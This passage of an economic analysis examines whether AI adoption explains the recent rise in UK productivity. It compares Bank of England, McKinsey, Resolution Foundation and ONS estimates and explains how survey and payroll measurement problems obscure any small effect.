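Bontadini and colleagues estimate only about 0.3 points a year for Europe. A model that includes research can therefore give a lower figure than the institute's, because the result also depends on how much a country invests in software, data and research. If British investment in these is closer to the rest of Europe's than to America's, 0.5 to 0.7 points would be optimistic even with faster innovation.

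## UK productivity statistics

UK productivity has grown faster since early 2024, around the time many firms began using AI. The Bank of England thinks AI has added only about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth and that most of the pickup has other causes. Official statistics can't confirm an effect that small, because estimates of productivity growth have differed by far more than 0.2 points depending on which of the main sources of workforce data is used.

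### Growth since early 2024

Output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.5% higher than a year earlier, and output per worker was 2.0% higher, according to ONS's *Labour productivity, UK* (2026). Output per hour grew faster because average hours per worker fell slightly.

Growth over a single year can mislead, however. On the new official measure, output per hour grew by 4.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 but by only 1.6% in the year to the fourth, according to McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles. Their figures imply a jump of about 2.6% in a single quarter at the end of 2024. Up to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew by about 3.3% a year measured from just before the jump, or about 2.3% a year measured from just after it. Moving the starting point by three months changes the annual growth rate by about one percentage point, which is more than the institute expects the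 UK to gain from closing the AI ambition gap.

The Bank of England published its November report 12 days before these quarterly figures came out, so its staff used other measures, including payroll records and counts of jobs. On these measures, output per worker and output per job grew by about 1.5% a year, above the Bank's assumed underlying trend of 1%.

### How the Bank explains the pickup

The Bank of England attributes much of the recent strength in productivity to the business cycle. In 2022 and 2023, firms struggled to recruit, and many kept more staff than they needed because they expected demand to recover, a practice economists call labour hoarding. Since early 2024, firms have hired less while output has continued to grow, which has raised output per worker. That can't go on indefinitely, and some firms have told the Bank's Agents that they cannot reduce their headcount any further.

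Higher labour costs may also have contributed. Increases in the National Living Wage and in employers' National Insurance, a payroll tax, made low-paid staff more expensive, and some employers cut those jobs. This can raise average productivity even if the remaining workers produce no more than before. For example, if a firm has eight people who each produce £60 an hour and two who each produce £20, the average is £52. Dismissing one of the two less productive workers raises the average by nearly 7% to £55.56, but reduces the firm's total output by about 4%.

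AI is the third possible cause, and the only one the Bank thinks would probably have a lasting effect on productivity growth. If AI explained most of the pickup, productivity should have risen much more in some industries than in others, because a software company can use AI for far more of its work than a restaurant can. The Bank finds that productivity growth varies no more between industries than it did before the pandemic. Growth has picked up in shops, hotels and restaurants, which have less use for AI. It has also picked up in information and communication, one of the industries best placed to gain from AI, but not above its pre-pandemic average.

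McKinsey found much the same using figures for the year to the third quarter of 2025. Industries with little exposure to AI, notably retail, wholesale and business support services such as cleaning, contributed most to productivity growth. Highly exposed industries contributed about 0.2 percentage points, because a fall in finance and insurance offset gains elsewhere. Productivity in information and communication grew by 4.6%, compared with 6.5% a year between 2014 and 2019. Across all industries, McKinsey found no meaningful correlation between AI exposure and the change in productivity growth. This result is more credible because McKinsey sells AI services and would have benefited from finding a link.

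The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, is less sure of the cause. Its *Macro Outlook Q3 2026* (2026) describes the revival as genuine but "as mysterious as its fall". It finds that workers across the economy are producing more, and that the improvement does not simply come from the least productive parts of the economy shrinking. Job cuts in low-paid industries are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, though employers may still have cut low-paid jobs within each industry.

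AI could still raise productivity in the industries that use it, even though it has not done so yet. *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, compares AI with the spread of computers in the United States. At first, much of the productivity growth came from the industries that made computers, chips and software. Later, it came mainly from other industries, particularly those that used computers most. In the UK, information and communication was the largest contributor to productivity growth between 2023 and 2025, but it had contributed more between 2010 and 2019. The UK could be at an early stage of the same process, but the figures would look much the same if AI never did much for the industries that use it.

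### The Bank's estimate and the institute's

The Bank based its figure of 0.1 to 0.2 points on a survey of executives, not on official productivity statistics. Executives on its Decision Maker Panel reported a 0.5% gain over three years, which the Bank converted to an annual rate (0.5 ÷ 3 = 0.17). The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how well the executives guessed. If they are right, AI accounts for about a tenth of the recent 1.5% annual growth in output per worker.

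The institute's estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 points is three or four times as large as the Bank's, but it is for what the UK could gain if firms used AI much better, which nobody has observed. The Bank estimates what AI has actually added since early 2024.

The institute's figure is for the gain that British firms are missing, so AI's potential would be that figure plus the gains so far, or 0.6 to 0.9 points a year. Dividing 0.15 by 0.6 therefore does not give the share of that potential that firms have captured. The sum assumes that the gains so far would continue at the same rate, and that both figures refer to the same kind of productivity.

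The Bank's estimate fits the institute's finding that firms have gained little from AI so far. But it is not evidence for the 0.5 to 0.7 points, because firms would also have gained little if AI had little more to offer.

### Fewer hours or more output

Output per hour can rise because output grows or because hours fall. Du warns that the revival came mostly from a fall in labour input.

A firm that produces £1,000,000 of output in 20,000 hours produces £50 an hour. If it produces the same amount the next year but records only 19,600 hours, its measured output per hour rises by 2% to £51.02. If AI helped staff finish the same work sooner, the firm has become better at its work. If the firm stopped paying for 400 hours in which staff had little to do, it has made a saving that it cannot repeat every year. If staff still worked 20,000 hours but 400 of them were not recorded, the firm's actual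 productivity has not changed.

According to Du, UK output grew by 1.3% a year in the two years to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.0% a year between 2016 and 2019. Hours worked grew by only 0.2% a year. Du cites a Resolution Foundation calculation that slower growth in hours accounted for 77% of the improvement in productivity growth, and concludes that this kind of productivity rise "is not an improvement in capability".

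That conclusion goes a little too far, because the split between output and hours cannot rule out AI as a cause. A firm that uses AI to do the same work with fewer people has become more capable, but in the national figures this would appear as fewer hours and unchanged output. Still, AI is unlikely to explain most of the slowdown in hours, since firms on the Bank's panel report almost no effect on employment, and several studies cited by the Bank found no clear effect on total employment.

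Output growth, which Du described as weak, has also since recovered to its late-2010s rate. Output rose by 2.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Hours fell by 0.5%, which still accounts for a fifth of the growth in output per hour. The Bank expects output growth to slow in 2027 as higher energy prices and interest rates reduce spending.

### Two ways of counting workers

The Labour Force Survey, which asks households about their work, seems to have overstated hours partly because people on holiday are less likely to respond. When statisticians filled in the missing hours from earlier answers, they probably counted some holidays as working time. The Bank notes that the survey implied people took less leave than the legal minimum, which is implausible.

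The main alternative to the household survey is the payroll information that employers send to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs. It covers far more people, but it leaves out the self-employed and lacks the hours data statisticians need. As The Productivity Institute's *Q2 2026* (2026) explains, the payroll-based estimate of output per hour multiplied the number of workers by average hours from the household survey. It therefore corrected the number of workers but kept the survey's error in hours.

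Over the six quarters to the start of 2026, the household survey showed 377,000 more employees while payroll records showed 133,000 fewer, according to London School of Economics figures cited by Du. In *UK national productivity trends*, Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026) calculated that output per worker rose by 2.8% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 based on payroll data, but by only 0.3% based on the survey. The difference is about 1.4 percentage points a year, at least seven times the Bank's estimate of the AI effect and twice the top of the institute's range.

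The ONS's new measure, called the component approach, uses the most reliable source for each of jobs, workers and hours, and adjusts for holidays and other absences. The table shows annual growth in output per hour under all three methods. The figures for the first two come from McKinsey, and those for the new measure come from McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles.

| Year to | Household survey | Payroll records | New measure |
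|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.1% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | −0.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The survey and payroll figures come from earlier releases, so later revisions to output may explain some of the differences. Even so, an economist looking for an AI effect in late 2025 could have concluded either that productivity was falling or that it was growing faster than the Bank's trend rate, depending on the source.

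Barbas and colleagues and the ONS both prefer payroll data to the survey for counting employees, and they are probably right. But the survey's errors have gone in both directions. Before 2023, it was counting fewer people in work, which made productivity growth look too high. Du points out that improvements to the survey since January 2024 have raised its count of people in work, which temporarily makes employment growth look too high and productivity growth too low. Comparing the survey's figures from before and after ChatGPT could therefore hide a real productivity gain.

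### AI in output and investment

AI shows up more clearly in output and investment figures than in productivity figures. Reuters' *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026) reports that AI-related industries are growing rapidly and investment in computer hardware has surged. To track AI activity, Bank staff add up the output of three industries: publishing, which includes AI software; computer programming and consultancy; and information services, which include data centres. Much of this output has nothing to do with AI, so the staff subtract the industries' longer-run growth. The Bank uses the remainder to estimate that new AI activity accounts for just under a fifth of UK growth in 2026.

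That does not mean AI caused a fifth of productivity growth. Suppose a consultant who produces £60 an hour installing accounting software switches to installing AI systems and still produces £60 an hour. The output of AI services rises, but productivity does not. Productivity would rise immediately if the consultant's new work were worth more per hour, or later if customers got more done with the new systems.

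In the two years to the second quarter of 2026, business investment grew by 3.7% a year after inflation, compared with 0.5% a year in the previous two years. In *AI and growth*, Allas (2026) sees hints in official data that AI played a role in this recovery, but no confirmation. Total investment, including housing and public projects, averaged 18.8% of national output over the two years of recovery, almost the same as the 18.6% between 2014 and 2019, so the UK has not yet had an investment boom by its own past standards.

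### What national figures can detect

People still use AI so lightly that it would have had little effect on national productivity even if it worked well. Suppose one worker in three uses AI for an hour and a half a week on tasks that would otherwise take two and a half hours. Each saves an hour, or 2.5% of a 40-hour week, so the saving across all workers is about 0.8%. If that built up over three years and people used all the saved time productively, it would add less than 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The one-in-three share is invented, but the result is not far above the Bank's estimate.

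An effect of that size would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in growth. If productivity growth typically varies by 1 percentage point from year to year for other reasons, and economists know what the trend would have been without AI, the time they need for a reasonably clear result is roughly:

years needed = (2 × 1 ÷ extra growth a year)²

Detecting extra growth of 0.6 points, the middle of the institute's range, would take about 11 years, and detecting 0.15 points would take nearly 180. The national total can therefore rule out a very large effect fairly soon, but it may never confirm a small one. Productivity growth in 2027, whether weak or strong, would not show whether AI had worked.

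Haskel told MNI that official figures can miss improvements in quality. For example, they may record changes in the price of individual pills but not better medical care. If AI helps a doctor choose the right treatment the first time, patients recover sooner and need fewer appointments, so measured output could even fall.

The Bank expects the ONS to publish industry data using the new method in February 2027. These data should show whether errors in recorded hours have hidden a productivity gain in industries such as law or finance. It would be most useful to compare each industry's recent growth with its own earlier trend, since the information and communication industry grew quickly long before ChatGPT.

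Data on individual firms would show AI's effect more clearly, because firms in the same industry face similar demand and labour costs but use AI to very different degrees. McKinsey cites research that found productivity gains of around 4% at firms that adopted AI. If firms producing a third of national output gained that much over three years, national productivity growth would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points a year, which could easily go unnoticed. A 4% difference between users and similar non-users would be much easier to detect in a sample of several thousand firms.

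Comparing firms can miss part of the productivity gain from AI. If firms that use AI well take customers from less productive rivals, national productivity rises even if no firm improves. McKinsey reports that such shifts accounted for 0.9 of the 2.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth in the United States between 2011 and 2019. Industry totals include these shifts, so economists need them as well as data on individual firms.

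The best test would also measure how intensively each firm uses AI. If AI is raising productivity, the gains should be largest at the heaviest users and appear only after their use increases. Labour hoarding would produce that pattern only if the heaviest users also had the most spare staff. Firms that were already growing quickly may buy more AI, so economists would need records from several years before adoption as well as after it. They could get much of this data by linking the answers on staff use in the government's adoption survey to official records of the same firms' output and employment.
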